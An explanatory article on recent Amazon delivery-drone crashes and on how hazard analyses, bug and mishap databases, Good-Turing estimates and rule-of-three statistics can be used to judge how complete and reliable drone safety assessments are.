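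Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed the design.

The anonymous source's description of the vote is enough to work out what the switches could have done:

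| Situation | Lidar | First switch | Second switch | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lidar is wrong in flight | Landed | Flying | Flying | Motors keep running |
| The lidar is wrong and one switch is stuck | Landed | Landed | Flying | Motors stop in the air |
| The drone lands too softly to push in the switches | Landed | Flying | Flying | Motors keep running on the ground |

Working switches on the MK27 would have outvoted a false lidar reading like the ones at Pendleton, which supports the anonymous sources. But the first and third rows contain the same three signals, so the vote can't distinguish a false lidar reading from a soft landing. The switches would prevent one failure but would occasionally cause another, and Amazon is right that a comparison of the two designs has to include both failures.

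The danger of the second failure, missing a real landing, depends on where the drone lands. The MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' gardens, where propellers that kept turning could injure someone. The MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres) and normally lands only at Amazon's own sites. One anonymous source suggested that this change might explain why Amazon removed the switches. But the change mainly reduces the danger of missing a real landing. It is a weak reason to give up protection against false touchdowns, because a drone that falls from 60 metres is just as dangerous wherever it was going to land.

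According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, Amazon later added "multiple sensor inputs" to keep false readings from causing another crash. Kudrna would not describe how these work. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much protection the change provides, because several sensors might still fail from the same cause, as the delivery drone's three lasers did in their wet housing.

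### Rain, dust or neither

Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the lidar more prone to errors caused by rain. FLYING reported that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The accident record gives the weather code as VMC (visual meteorological conditions), which means that visibility and distance from cloud were good enough to fly by sight. That can be true in light rain, so the code is consistent with both accounts.

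FLYING's account is better supported because it cites the final report for the weather. The accounts may conflict because a weather station can miss a brief local shower. The probable cause includes the software update but not rain, so the update is better established.

Whether the false readings depended on rain affects what an engineer would test next. If rain triggered them, the engineer would spray water in front of the lidar and might ban flights in rain until the problem was fixed. If the update caused them in dry air too, that ban would provide false reassurance. Spraying the lidar and testing the update in dry air both cost little compared with a crash, so a manufacturer has little reason to run only one of these tests.

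In January 2025, within weeks of the Pendleton crashes, Amazon paused its commercial flights and said that dust near Phoenix could, in extremely rare cases, also cause inaccurate altitude readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March, and deliveries resumed in April. A rule that no single height sensor may stop the motors would help against either cause, and against causes that nobody has identified.

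### A crane raised after the scan

At Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, the MK30s probably knew their own height but had no warning of a crane across their route. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* and its companion page on the second drone, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), reproduce the NTSB's account:

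| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane's crew raises it |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stops, about 150 feet (46 metres) west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends, about 160 feet (49 metres) east of the crane |

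Both drones hit the crane, and a battery fire followed. Nobody was hurt. The failed assumption was that a route clear at 06:58 would stay clear until the midday scan. The crane was already on site during the morning scan, but its boom was still down.

An analyst could have found this problem by applying the HAZOP guideword "early" to the obstacle scan, since the crew scanned before the obstacle existed. An analyst using STPA would ask how old the information behind each "launch" command could be. An FMEA of the drone's parts would probably miss the problem, because the scan result could be out of date even if the crew carried out the scan perfectly.

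If the midday scan took place at noon, an obstacle that went up at a random time during the morning would stay unreported for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would reduce that average to half an hour. They would also have detected this crane, which had been standing for at least an hour and 49 minutes when the first drone hit it.

In addition to Amazon's scans, the MK30 has sense-and-avoid equipment, according to the Ars Technica story quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). If the crew overlooked 1% of obstacles and the equipment independently missed 1%, a drone would have no warning of one obstacle in 10,000. But the morning scan can't detect a crane that goes up later, so the drone would have no warning of one in 100 such obstacles. Multiplying the two percentages would understate the danger from these obstacles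 a hundredfold.

The first drone's recorded track shows it holding its easterly course at about 200 feet (61 metres), with no turn or climb to avoid the crane, until the data stopped. At the MK30's usual speed of 67 miles (108 kilometres) per hour, it was then about a second and a half from the crane. The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the drone didn't turn or climb. One possible explanation is that the crane had a lattice extension, an open metal framework that may be harder to detect than a solid wall.

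The heights are also uncertain. The crane operator said the top of the crane was at 197.3 feet (60 metres), just below the drones' planned altitude, and estimated that they hit it at 150 to 165 feet (46 to 50 metres). The second drone's track shows a drop from 200 to 60 feet in its last four seconds. FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the drop began before the impact. A fall after the impact seems more likely, because an object takes about three seconds to fall that far and the track ends beyond the crane. If the drone had begun to descend before the impact, investigators would also have to explain an unplanned descent.

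Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* describes the inquiry as a Class 3 investigation, which looks for safety issues behind an accident. As of August 2026, the NTSB had published a factual report but no probable cause. The timing of the scan is well established, but the NTSB has not determined how much that timing contributed to the collision compared with the failure to detect the crane in flight.

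### The second launch

The second drone took off seven minutes and 22 seconds after the first one's data stopped. It was still on the ground when the first drone hit the crane, so an order to stop launches would have saved it.

The crane operator knew about the collision at 09:49 and was examining the damage when the second drone arrived. The NTSB's account doesn't establish when Amazon's staff learned that they had lost the first drone. They may have had no alert, received one and misunderstood it, or known about the loss but had no rule to stop launching. Each possibility needs a different remedy, and an STPA of the whole operation would consider all of them. An analysis of one drone could miss the problem, since launching the second drone was unsafe only because of the first one's collision.

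The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes indicate a "systemic problem". This is a fair conclusion even without a probable cause, because the first drone might have had an isolated fault, but the second is very unlikely to have had an unrelated fault at the same crane. The argument also applies to Pendleton, although the four minutes between those crashes left much less time to act. A fleet's hazard list could therefore usefully include "continues flying after an unexplained loss".

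Driverless cars also depend on information that can go out of date. Waymo's driverless cars had several incidents in freeway construction zones in 2026. A lane that was open on a car's last trip may be closed on the next, and crews may set out cones before anyone updates the map. A car can often slow down while its software identifies what has changed, whereas a drone in forward flight has to turn or climb. In both cases, an analyst should ask how long the system may rely on a piece of information before checking it again.

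### A wrong belief about the aircraft itself

A YFQ-42A, an uncrewed military jet that General Atomics developed for the US Air Force, crashed in California on 6 April 2026 after its autopilot miscalculated the jet's weight and centre of gravity. An aircraft can become difficult or impossible to control if its centre of gravity, the point at which it balances, is too far forward or back.

The parcel drone shows how such an error can arise. Suppose the empty drone weighs 18 kilograms and carries a 2-kilogram parcel 30 centimetres in front of its balance point. The parcel moves the balance point forward by

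2 × 0.3 ÷ (18 + 2) = 0.03 metres

or 3 centimetres. If the parcel sticks in its compartment but the software registers a successful delivery, the autopilot will assume that the drone is 10% lighter than it is and balanced in the wrong place. Feedback from the motion sensors can correct a small error. With a larger one, the drone may pitch over before the correction takes effect.

The failed assumption in the YFQ-42A crash was that the autopilot's figures matched the real aircraft. A miscalculation like this can happen without any part breaking, so an FMEA limited to hardware could miss it. A HAZOP team could find it by applying "more" and "less" to the calculated weight. An STPA team would ask where the autopilot gets the weight and what could make it wrong. On an airliner, ground staff calculate the weight and balance, and pilots check the result before takeoff. An autonomous aircraft needs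 replacements for both the calculation and the check.

### A cable above the garden

An Amazon drone crashed in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, on 20 November 2026. It had made a delivery and was climbing away when it hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, it landed on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed and became tangled in power lines. The electricity company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove the drone. Amazon said nobody was hurt.

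Investigators have not published any findings. The FAA opened an investigation, and its first notice describes only what the drone hit. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating, but according to the account on Slashdot, the agency is gathering information before deciding whether to investigate. What the drone's software registered about the cable is therefore unknown.

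A witness quoted in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) realised before the drone climbed that it was "under a wire". The cameras may have missed the cable, or the software may have detected it during the descent but failed to account for it during the climb. The drone may also have drifted sideways while hovering. A sensor for thin objects would help with the first problem. For the other two, the drone could retrace its descent, since it had already flown that path without hitting anything.

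The cable was a foreseeable hazard, because another MK30 had clipped an overhead internet cable while climbing away from a delivery in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025. According to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*, that drone made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, an emergency descent to a clear spot. Its propellers had some damage, but nobody was hurt. The February 2025 MK30 crash in the NTSB's report also happened during a test of the climb after a delivery. An FHA that treats this climb as a separate phase would prompt analysts to consider obstacles above the delivery site.

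The FAA investigated the Waco strike, but the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. That is understandable for an agency with limited staff, but the severity of an accident is a poor guide to how much engineers can learn from it. The same kind of cable strike can damage only a propeller in one garden and bring a drone down on a roof in another.

### Hindsight in judging an analysis

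The guideword that would have predicted a crash is easy to find afterward. Because of hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. "Early" fits the Tolleson scan, but before the crash, a team applying eight guidewords to 60 commands and messages would have had 480 rows to consider, and the row about the scan might have seemed no more urgent than the others.

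The claim that a method could have listed a failure is therefore weak. HAZOP and STPA have such broad categories that an analyst can fit almost any accident into one of them afterwards. Better evidence comes from what people knew or did before the crash:

| Crash | Evidence from before it | What was harder to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Pendleton | False touchdown signals probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, and the MK27 reportedly required two sensors to agree | That this update would produce false readings |
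| Tolleson | Amazon already scanned for new obstacles twice a day | That a crane present during the scan would go up soon afterwards |
| Huntington Woods | An MK30 had hit a cable in Waco a year earlier | Possibly the exact position of the cable |

The evidence that the accident was foreseeable is strongest for Huntington Woods, because the same model had already hit the same kind of object in the same phase of flight. At Tolleson, the scans are evidence that someone had thought of new obstacles, though not necessarily of one that would appear between scans. At Pendleton, the failure mode was foreseeable, but its immediate cause may not have been.

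Engineers can also foresee a failure without preventing it. Amazon's engineers might have left overhead cables off their list of hazards, listed them but judged the risk acceptable, or added a safeguard that didn't work. Better brainstorming would help only in the first case. The published accounts of these crashes don't include Amazon's hazard analyses, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened. Investigators could make their reports more useful by publishing the relevant rows of the manufacturer's analysis and the date of each.

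A blind test on drone crashes, like the one in which analysts did not know about the reactor accident, would remove the effect of hindsight. Researchers should also count how many other problems each team listed, because a warning about the crane is much more useful in a list of 50 urgent problems than in a list of 5,000 unranked ones.

### Accidents that did not happen

Accident reports give a biased picture of how well hazard analysis works. Suppose a drone has 100 possible causes of a crash, and its engineers find 90 and eliminate them. Every later crash will come from the ten they missed. Someone who read only the accident reports would find that the analysis had failed every time, although it had helped the engineers eliminate 90% of the causes.

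To measure this success, researchers would need records of what engineers changed because of an analysis, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Companies have little reason to publish the dangerous designs they abandoned. Even if they did, nobody could be sure that each design would have caused a crash.

Individual cases also can't establish how often a failure happens. At least two MK30s crashed during Amazon's commercial operations in 2026, the one in Huntington Woods and one that hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* describes the Richardson crash. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of flights. Amazon said in November that its drones made nearly 6,000 flights a day. If they had flown that often all year, they would have made about 1.9 million flights by the date of the Huntington Woods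 crash. But Amazon also reported delivering only "hundreds of thousands" of packages in 2026, so the daily figure had probably risen during the year.

Two crashes would be about one per million flights if the total were 1.9 million, and four per million if it were 500,000. Chance adds more uncertainty, because a fleet that averages one crash a year could easily have two or none in a given year.

The daily figure shows why crashes keep revealing new causes. At 6,000 flights a day, a combination of circumstances that occurs once in a million flights will arise about every five and a half months. A test programme of 10,000 flights would have only a 1% chance of encountering it.

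## Bug and accident records, and estimates of what is still unseen

A large drone fleet has many small failures for every crash that reaches the news. Researchers have collected such failures, along with bugs in drone software, and sorted them into categories. The count in each category shows which kinds are common, and the number of kinds that appear only once gives a rough idea of how often an unlisted kind will occur.

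### A hundred mishaps with small drones

*Hazards Identification and Analysis for Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Belcastro, Newman and colleagues, 2017) used government, police and media reports to analyse 100 accidents and incidents involving civilian drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg). The team was led from NASA's Langley Research Center. Four of the 100 were accidents, two of them fatal.

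| Primary cause | Mishaps |
|---|---|
| Flight controls | 15 |
| Flight crew, including the remote pilot | 14 |
| Propulsion | 9 |
| Lost radio link | 8 |
| Software | 6 |
| Sensors | 2 |
| Remote control | 2 |
| Wind shear | 2 |
| Other | 10 |
| Undetermined | 32 |

The ranking is fragile because 32 of the mishaps, almost a third, have no known cause. If software caused nine of them, it would tie with flight controls for first place.

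The team also recorded the chain of events before each mishap, since breaking the chain at any point might have prevented the mishap. The chains ranged from one event to nine. The most common combination of aircraft problem, outside problem and abnormal flight was "None / Unknown" for all three.

They then gathered more than 100 descriptions of planned drone uses, such as parcel delivery and wildfire monitoring, and brainstormed how each would differ from flying one drone within sight. They had already identified six hazards from the mishaps, including loss of control and failure to avoid an obstacle. The brainstorming added eight more, for a total of 14. The new hazards include hostile takeover, failures that spread from one drone to another, and unsafe decisions by the drone itself.

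Amazon's two false landings at Pendleton, seven years later, fit the category of unsafe decisions, but that category is broad enough to fit most accidents with autonomous drones. The risk assessment that followed NASA's list covered only the first seven hazards, so it left out the drone's own decisions.

### What pilots and witnesses wrote

For *A Grounded Theory of UAS Reported Accidents*, Paradis, Mbaye and colleagues read 101 drone reports that the FAA had released, with entry dates from April 2016 to July 2022. They started without any categories and used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers group similar phrases from the source material and revise the groups as they read.

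They ended up with three categories. "Control Interference" covers how pilots lost control, "Reviewing" covers checks before a flight and inspections of the wreckage, and "Reporting" covers what people told owners and authorities. Only the first is mainly about failures. It includes sudden loss of power, drifting, and "drone takeover", in which the automation steps in to prevent one accident and causes another. For example, one drone lost its radio link, began its automatic flight home, and hit a building.

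The narratives also include three reports of pilots who cut themselves on the propellers after grabbing a drone that was still flying. An engineer working through the drone's functions might not list this failure.

Paradis and colleagues did not calculate how common each category was, because the reports vary too much in detail. One report records only that a pilot passed a drone on the approach to a runway and took no evasive action. Others include the manufacturer's analysis of the wreckage.

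### Bugs in two autopilots

Developers of the free autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot discuss and fix bugs in public, which gives researchers far more detail than most accident reports do. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Taylor, Boubin and colleagues, classifies 277 bugs from 2016 to 2020 and counts a bug as dangerous if it caused a crash or a fly-away.

| Cause | Bugs | Dangerous bugs | Share that is dangerous |
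|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic: valid code that does the wrong thing | 183 | 24 | 13% |
| Sensor: code that misuses sensor readings | 63 | 23 | 37% |
| Memory: code that reads or writes the wrong memory | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| Concurrency: tasks that interfere with each other | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Other | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 277 | 59 | 21% |

In one semantic bug, ArduPilot treated a height above sea level as a height above the launch point. In one sensor bug, a failed satellite receiver reported a speed of zero. The software classified the aircraft as stalled and crashed, so it shut down the motors in flight.

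Taylor and colleagues list 17 crashes from sensor bugs and 18 from semantic bugs, about the same number, although they call sensor bugs the leading cause of bug-related crashes. Memory bugs are rare but much more likely to be dangerous. *Avis*, a paper by some of the same researchers, covers an overlapping sample of 215 bugs, in which sensor bugs made up 20% of the total and 40% of those that caused crashes.

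Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) studied the same two autopilots in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* but categorised the bugs differently. They collected 569 bugs, judged 168 of them specific to drones, and sorted those by eight causes: limits, mathematics, mismatches between hardware and software, the order of operations, parameters, hardware support, correction of sensor data, and initialisation. In one case, the software converted a pressure reading before the temperature reading, although the pressure conversion needs the temperature result. Two researchers spent half a year labelling the bugs, and they acknowledge that other classifications are possible.

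These studies cover only bugs that somebody noticed. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, used AI agents to look for the rest. One agent read the code and suggested flaws, a second wrote and ran simulator tests, and a third checked the flight logs. The agents proposed 428 flaws. The team set aside 235 because they involved equipment the simulator could not represent, such as winches and camera mounts. After testing the others and reviewing the results by hand, the researchers confirmed 105 previously unknown flaws:

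| Category | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mishandled command inputs | 57 |
| Inconsistent information inside the autopilot | 29 |
| Departures from the communication protocol | 11 |
| Safeguards that don't apply when they should | 8 |

PX4 checks a planned route against the no-fly zones when the operator uploads the route. If the operator adds a zone later, PX4 doesn't reliably check the route again, so the drone can fly into the new zone. Similarly, the crane at Tolleson went up after Amazon's morning scan.

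The earlier count of concurrency bugs may be low partly because these bugs are hard to notice. Liang and colleagues found a data race, in which the result depends on which task acts first, that can cause PX4 to ignore a pause command and continue to the next waypoint. Taylor and colleagues thought that PX4's system for passing messages between tasks prevents such races.

### Categories that do not match

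These collections use categories that don't correspond, which makes them hard to combine into one list. The three failures below all come from the FAA narratives. The middle column gives Paradis and colleagues' own groupings, and the outer columns show where each failure falls under the other two studies' definitions.

| Failure | NASA mishap category | Category in the FAA narratives | Autopilot bug category |
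|---|---|---|---|
| A gust blows the drone into a parked car | Wind shear or "other" | Drifting | None, if the code worked as designed |
| The link fails and the drone hits a building on its way home | Lost radio link | Drone takeover | None, if the code worked as designed |
| A spelling mistake in the code makes the drone read its latitude as its altitude | Software | Drifting | Semantic |

The last drone left its planned area and lost height, which suggests drifting. The cause became clear only when a security department and the drone company investigated.

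Categories with the same name can also cover different problems. NASA's "sensors" category, which contains 2% of mishaps, covers failures of the sensors themselves. The "sensor" category in Taylor and colleagues' study, which contains 23% of bugs, covers code that mishandles readings, so adding the two figures would be meaningless.

An agreed taxonomy would need at least three separate fields for each failure: what happened to the aircraft, what caused it, and whether any part or code departed from its design. The entries for the drone that hit the building would be "hit a building", "lost link" and "no known departure", and researchers could compare that accident with other failures on any field.

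### Reading reports by computer

Researchers also use text mining when there are too many reports for a person to read. Paradis and colleagues describe two earlier projects on drones used to fight wildfires. In one, software used named-entity recognition to turn mishap reports into FMEA tables. People first mark phrases in a sample of reports as causes, failures or effects, and a program learns to mark similar phrases in new reports. If a report describes a gust that pushed a drone into a parked car, the program might enter "gust of wind" in the cause column and "hit a parked car" in the effect column.

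The other project used topic modelling, which needs no marked phrases. A language model converts each report into a list of numbers so that reports with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software then groups similar reports and lists the typical words in each group. An analyst who sees "battery", "voltage" and "landing" in one group might name it "power loss". The researchers used the results to find material for a fishbone diagram, in which possible causes branch off from one outcome.

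Both techniques can misread ordinary language. In the FAA reports, "lost" can refer to power, signal or altitude, or to wreckage that fell in a lake. One pilot could not say whether anyone had fired a gun because a bulldozer was running nearby. A program that extracted "gun was fired" from that report would record an uncertain event as fact, although the pilot later found what looked like a bullet inside the drone. Paradis and colleagues suggest using their hand-sorted phrases to test how reliable topic models are.

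Better software can't recover what a reporter left out, and it can make weak data look stronger than it is. If a program fills in an FMEA's occurrence score by counting reports, the score will depend partly on which failures people report.

### Missing reports

Very few of the reports that Belcastro and colleagues read gave the wind or weather, so their count of three weather-related events is probably too low. Paradis and colleagues found no mention of fatigue or workload in the FAA narratives, although drone pilots had named both in a survey as causes of mishaps. Pilots may be more willing to mention fatigue in a survey than in a report to the agency that regulates them.

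The mix of operators also affects accident records. In the first years of NASA's collection, most reports came from universities and agencies flying with FAA authorisation. Later reports came mostly from hobbyists and included many more injuries and much more property damage. NASA's team took this as evidence that hobby flights needed better safety requirements. Reporting could explain part of the difference, because a hobbyist may tell nobody about a drone that falls in an empty field, but an injury may appear in the news.

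Bug records have gaps of their own. Taylor and colleagues started with more than 22,000 issues and filtered them to 1,379 closed issues labelled "bug". Requiring an accepted fix reduced these to 489. Researchers need the fix to understand the cause, but this rule tends to exclude bugs that nobody could reproduce, such as the intermittent takeoff fault that never appeared in the HIFuzz team's simulator. The team also put five bugs back into the code and found that developers had understated the range of conditions that could trigger them.

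Flight logs avoid some of these problems because the drone records them automatically. *An Exploratory Investigation of Log Anomalies in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied how to trace unusual flight data back to bugs in the code. But manufacturers hold most of the logs from commercial fleets.

None of the collections includes total hours flown, so they can show which causes are more common among reported failures, but not how often drones fail.

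### The chance that the next failure is new

Suppose the delivery drone's operator has recorded 200 failures and sorted them into kinds, 12 of which have occurred only once. The recorded kinds' shares of the failures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for kinds that haven't been seen yet. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the total probability of these unseen kinds the "missing mass". According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), the usual way of estimating it comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

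The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ all failures seen

which here is 12 ÷ 200 = 6%. To see why it works, imagine removing one report from the pile and asking whether the other 199 contain a failure of the same kind. For 12 of the 200 reports the answer is no, so each of those would have been a surprise. The next report should surprise the operator about as often.

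The 6% is the estimated share of future failures that will be of a new kind, not the share of kinds that are still unseen. If the fleet has one failure a week, a new kind should appear about every 17 weeks. The estimate doesn't indicate how severe the new kinds of failure will be.

The 6% figure also doesn't show how many kinds are missing. If a single unseen kind accounts for all of it, the next 50 failures have a 95% chance of including that kind. If it is spread over 600 kinds with a probability of 0.01% each, finding and fixing ten of them would reduce the 6% only to about 5.9%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that driverless cars may face such a "heavy tail" of rare triggering events. Finding enough of them to be confident of safety could then be too expensive.

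The estimate is also rough for small samples. *STADS* (2018), which applies it to automated software testing, cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/*n* for *n* observations. For 200 failures, the typical error is at most about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be close to zero or above 10%.

Good and Turing's reasoning assumes that failures occur independently and that all kinds are equally likely to be reported, and neither is quite true of a drone fleet. If two drones hit the same crane within minutes, the collision counts as a kind seen twice. The number of kinds seen once is then one lower than if only one drone had hit it, so the estimate of what is still unseen falls, although the fleet is no better understood.

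### How the categories change the estimate

The choice of categories affects the estimate more than any of this. If the operator's 12 kinds of failure seen once include the false touchdowns from the wet laser, the wrapping and the hedge, merging those three into one kind leaves nine kinds seen once, and the estimate falls to 4.5%. If the operator described every failure down to the address and the minute, all 200 would be unique and the estimate would be 100%.

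NASA's mishap data show the same effect with real failures. Belcastro and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they published the counts it needs:

| How the failures are sorted | Number counted | Kinds seen once | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By primary cause | 100 mishaps | 0 | 0% |
| By individual event in the chain | 139 events | 17 | 12% |
| By the whole chain of events | 100 mishaps | 62 | 62% |

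The total of 139 events is the sum of the individual entries. One published subtotal is ten higher than the sum of its entries, and using it would lower the middle estimate to 11%. The events are not independent, because several can come from the same mishap.

The 0% estimate is also misleading because ten of the 68 mishaps with a known cause are in the category "other", which could contain ten different causes. If it does, each of those ten mishaps had a cause that no other mishap shared, and the estimate rises to 15%.

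All three estimates could be useful to someone. An insurer may care only about broad causes, while an investigator should expect most new mishaps to follow an unfamiliar chain of events. Analysts should choose their categories before they count, because otherwise they can pick the ones that give the answer they want. Good-Turing figures from different drone makers can't be compared unless the makers agree on a taxonomy.

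The 105 new autopilot flaws show how coarse categories hide unexpected flaws. Most of them would count as semantic bugs in Taylor and colleagues' classification. Someone who used the older records to estimate the chance of a new category would have correctly expected few, but would have learned nothing about these flaws.

### Stopping when the categories stop changing

Researchers who classify bugs often stop at "saturation", when new cases no longer change the categories. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) used this rule for bugs in ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. Three researchers labelled 121 bugs, and their categories were stable after three rounds.

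Saturation is a practical rule for deciding when to stop classifying, but it is weak evidence that the classification is complete. The researchers added a label only when no existing one fitted, so an unusual bug could have been placed under a broad label. The last round may also be small. If it had 40 bugs and all of them fitted existing labels, the chance that the next bug needs a new one could still be as high as 7%.

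Researchers have tried stricter versions for driverless cars. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats the problem like collecting a full set of picture cards. It adds an imaginary category with a chosen frequency to the known ones and simulates how many traffic scenarios engineers would have to record to see every category at least once. If the real data set is that large, they can be fairly confident that it includes every category more common than the imaginary one.

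Engineers need about 300 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing a given category that makes up 1% of traffic. If there are 100 such categories, they need about 760 scenarios to have the same chance of seeing all of them. These numbers depend on how broadly the engineers define a category, and the method offers no assurance about anything rarer than the chosen frequency.

Seeing a condition once may not be enough either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to machine learning by also counting conditions that have too few examples. An engineer would have little reason to trust a landing network in snow if it had seen only one snowy garden. The researchers developed the measure for sensing devices, and drone makers seem to have made little use of such estimates.

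### Hours without an accident

A fleet that has had no accidents has no kinds of accident to count, but its flight hours still limit how high its accident rate could plausibly be. If the probability of an accident per flight hour is *p*, the chance of flying *n* hours without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. By this calculation, called the rule of three, an operator with *n* accident-free hours can claim a rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

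A fleet of 1,000 drones that each fly ten hours a day accumulates 10,000 hours a day:

| Accident rate to support | Accident-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million | 82 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 820 years |

The last three rates are the limits for a catastrophic failure condition at EASA's level V, at level VI and on an airliner. Flight hours alone can't support the strictest limit in any useful time. One accident on record raises the flight time needed to support a rate of 10⁻⁶ to about 4.7 million hours, which would take the fleet nearly 16 months.

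Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence here means that if the true rate were higher than the claimed limit, the chance of seeing no accidents would be at most 5%. People often mistake this for a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. For driverless cars, they suggest one fatal accident in 10¹⁰ miles might be a realistic target. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive 30 billion miles without a death to support a claim of meeting that target.

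Hours may also be the wrong unit, because a delivery drone faces different dangers while cruising and while landing. Ten hours of cruising are poor evidence that it can land safely in a garden. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) proposes using the probability of failure per scenario, with test scenarios drawn as often as they occur in real operation. An operator could apply the rule of three to landings, and 3,000 landings without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

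### Using what engineers already know

The rule of three does not distinguish between a carefully analysed drone and an untested prototype. In Bayesian statistics, assessors instead start with a probability based on what they already know and update it as evidence arrives. This can shorten the test, but when there are few or no accidents, the result depends heavily on the starting probability.

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks assessors for only a little prior knowledge and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose engineers are 80% confident, before the fleet flies, that the accident rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷ per hour. They want to show that it is below 10⁻⁶. The least favourable assumption consistent with their belief is that there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ and a 20% chance that it is just above 10⁻⁶. After *n* hours without an accident,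 their confidence that the drone meets the target is at least

0.8*g* ÷ (0.8*g* + 0.2*b*)

where *g* is the chance of *n* accident-free hours at the good rate and *b* is the chance at the bad one. This reaches 95% after about 1.7 million hours, so the fleet needs less than six months instead of ten. If the engineers were only 50% confident at the start, they would need 3.3 million hours, slightly more than under the rule of three.

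The saving therefore depends on whether the 80% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on evidence such as simulation and checks on simple safety systems that don't use machine learning. A drone maker that doubts its hazard list is complete has a weaker case for starting at 80%, so that doubt affects the statistics as well as the design.

Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines testing in which the tests resemble each other. If a drone lands 1,000 times in the same garden, those landings are closer to one test than to 1,000. Salako and Zhao found that if assessors begin such testing below a minimum level of confidence that the system is reliable enough, even a long run of successes eventually makes them less confident.

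### After an update or a move

These calculations assume that future flights will be like past ones. But a software update changes the drone, and flying in a new city exposes it to different gardens, cables and weather. If the operator updates the fleet every month and counts only the hours since the last update, it never has more than about 300,000 hours, which would support a rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ however many years the fleet has flown. Counting the earlier hours as well would assume that the update made nothing worse, which was false at Pendleton.

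Carmakers who follow ISO 21448 have the same problem. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they may have to reconsider whether the remaining risk is acceptable if traffic rules or the surroundings change, and they must plan before release how they will monitor cars on the road.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, seek a compromise between keeping all the evidence from before a change and discarding it. In their example, an unchanged driverless car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving, compared with 14% in winter. They want to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios.

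With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios have about the same effect as 120 summer ones, and adding more has less and less effect.

The example uses invented driving records, so the exchange rate would differ for other vehicles and assumptions. It also depends on the belief that the new conditions are no worse. An operator moving from a dry suburb to a rainy city with more overhead cables could not honestly start at 90%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work, but Zhao and colleagues had already proposed a similar calculation for a new version of a car.

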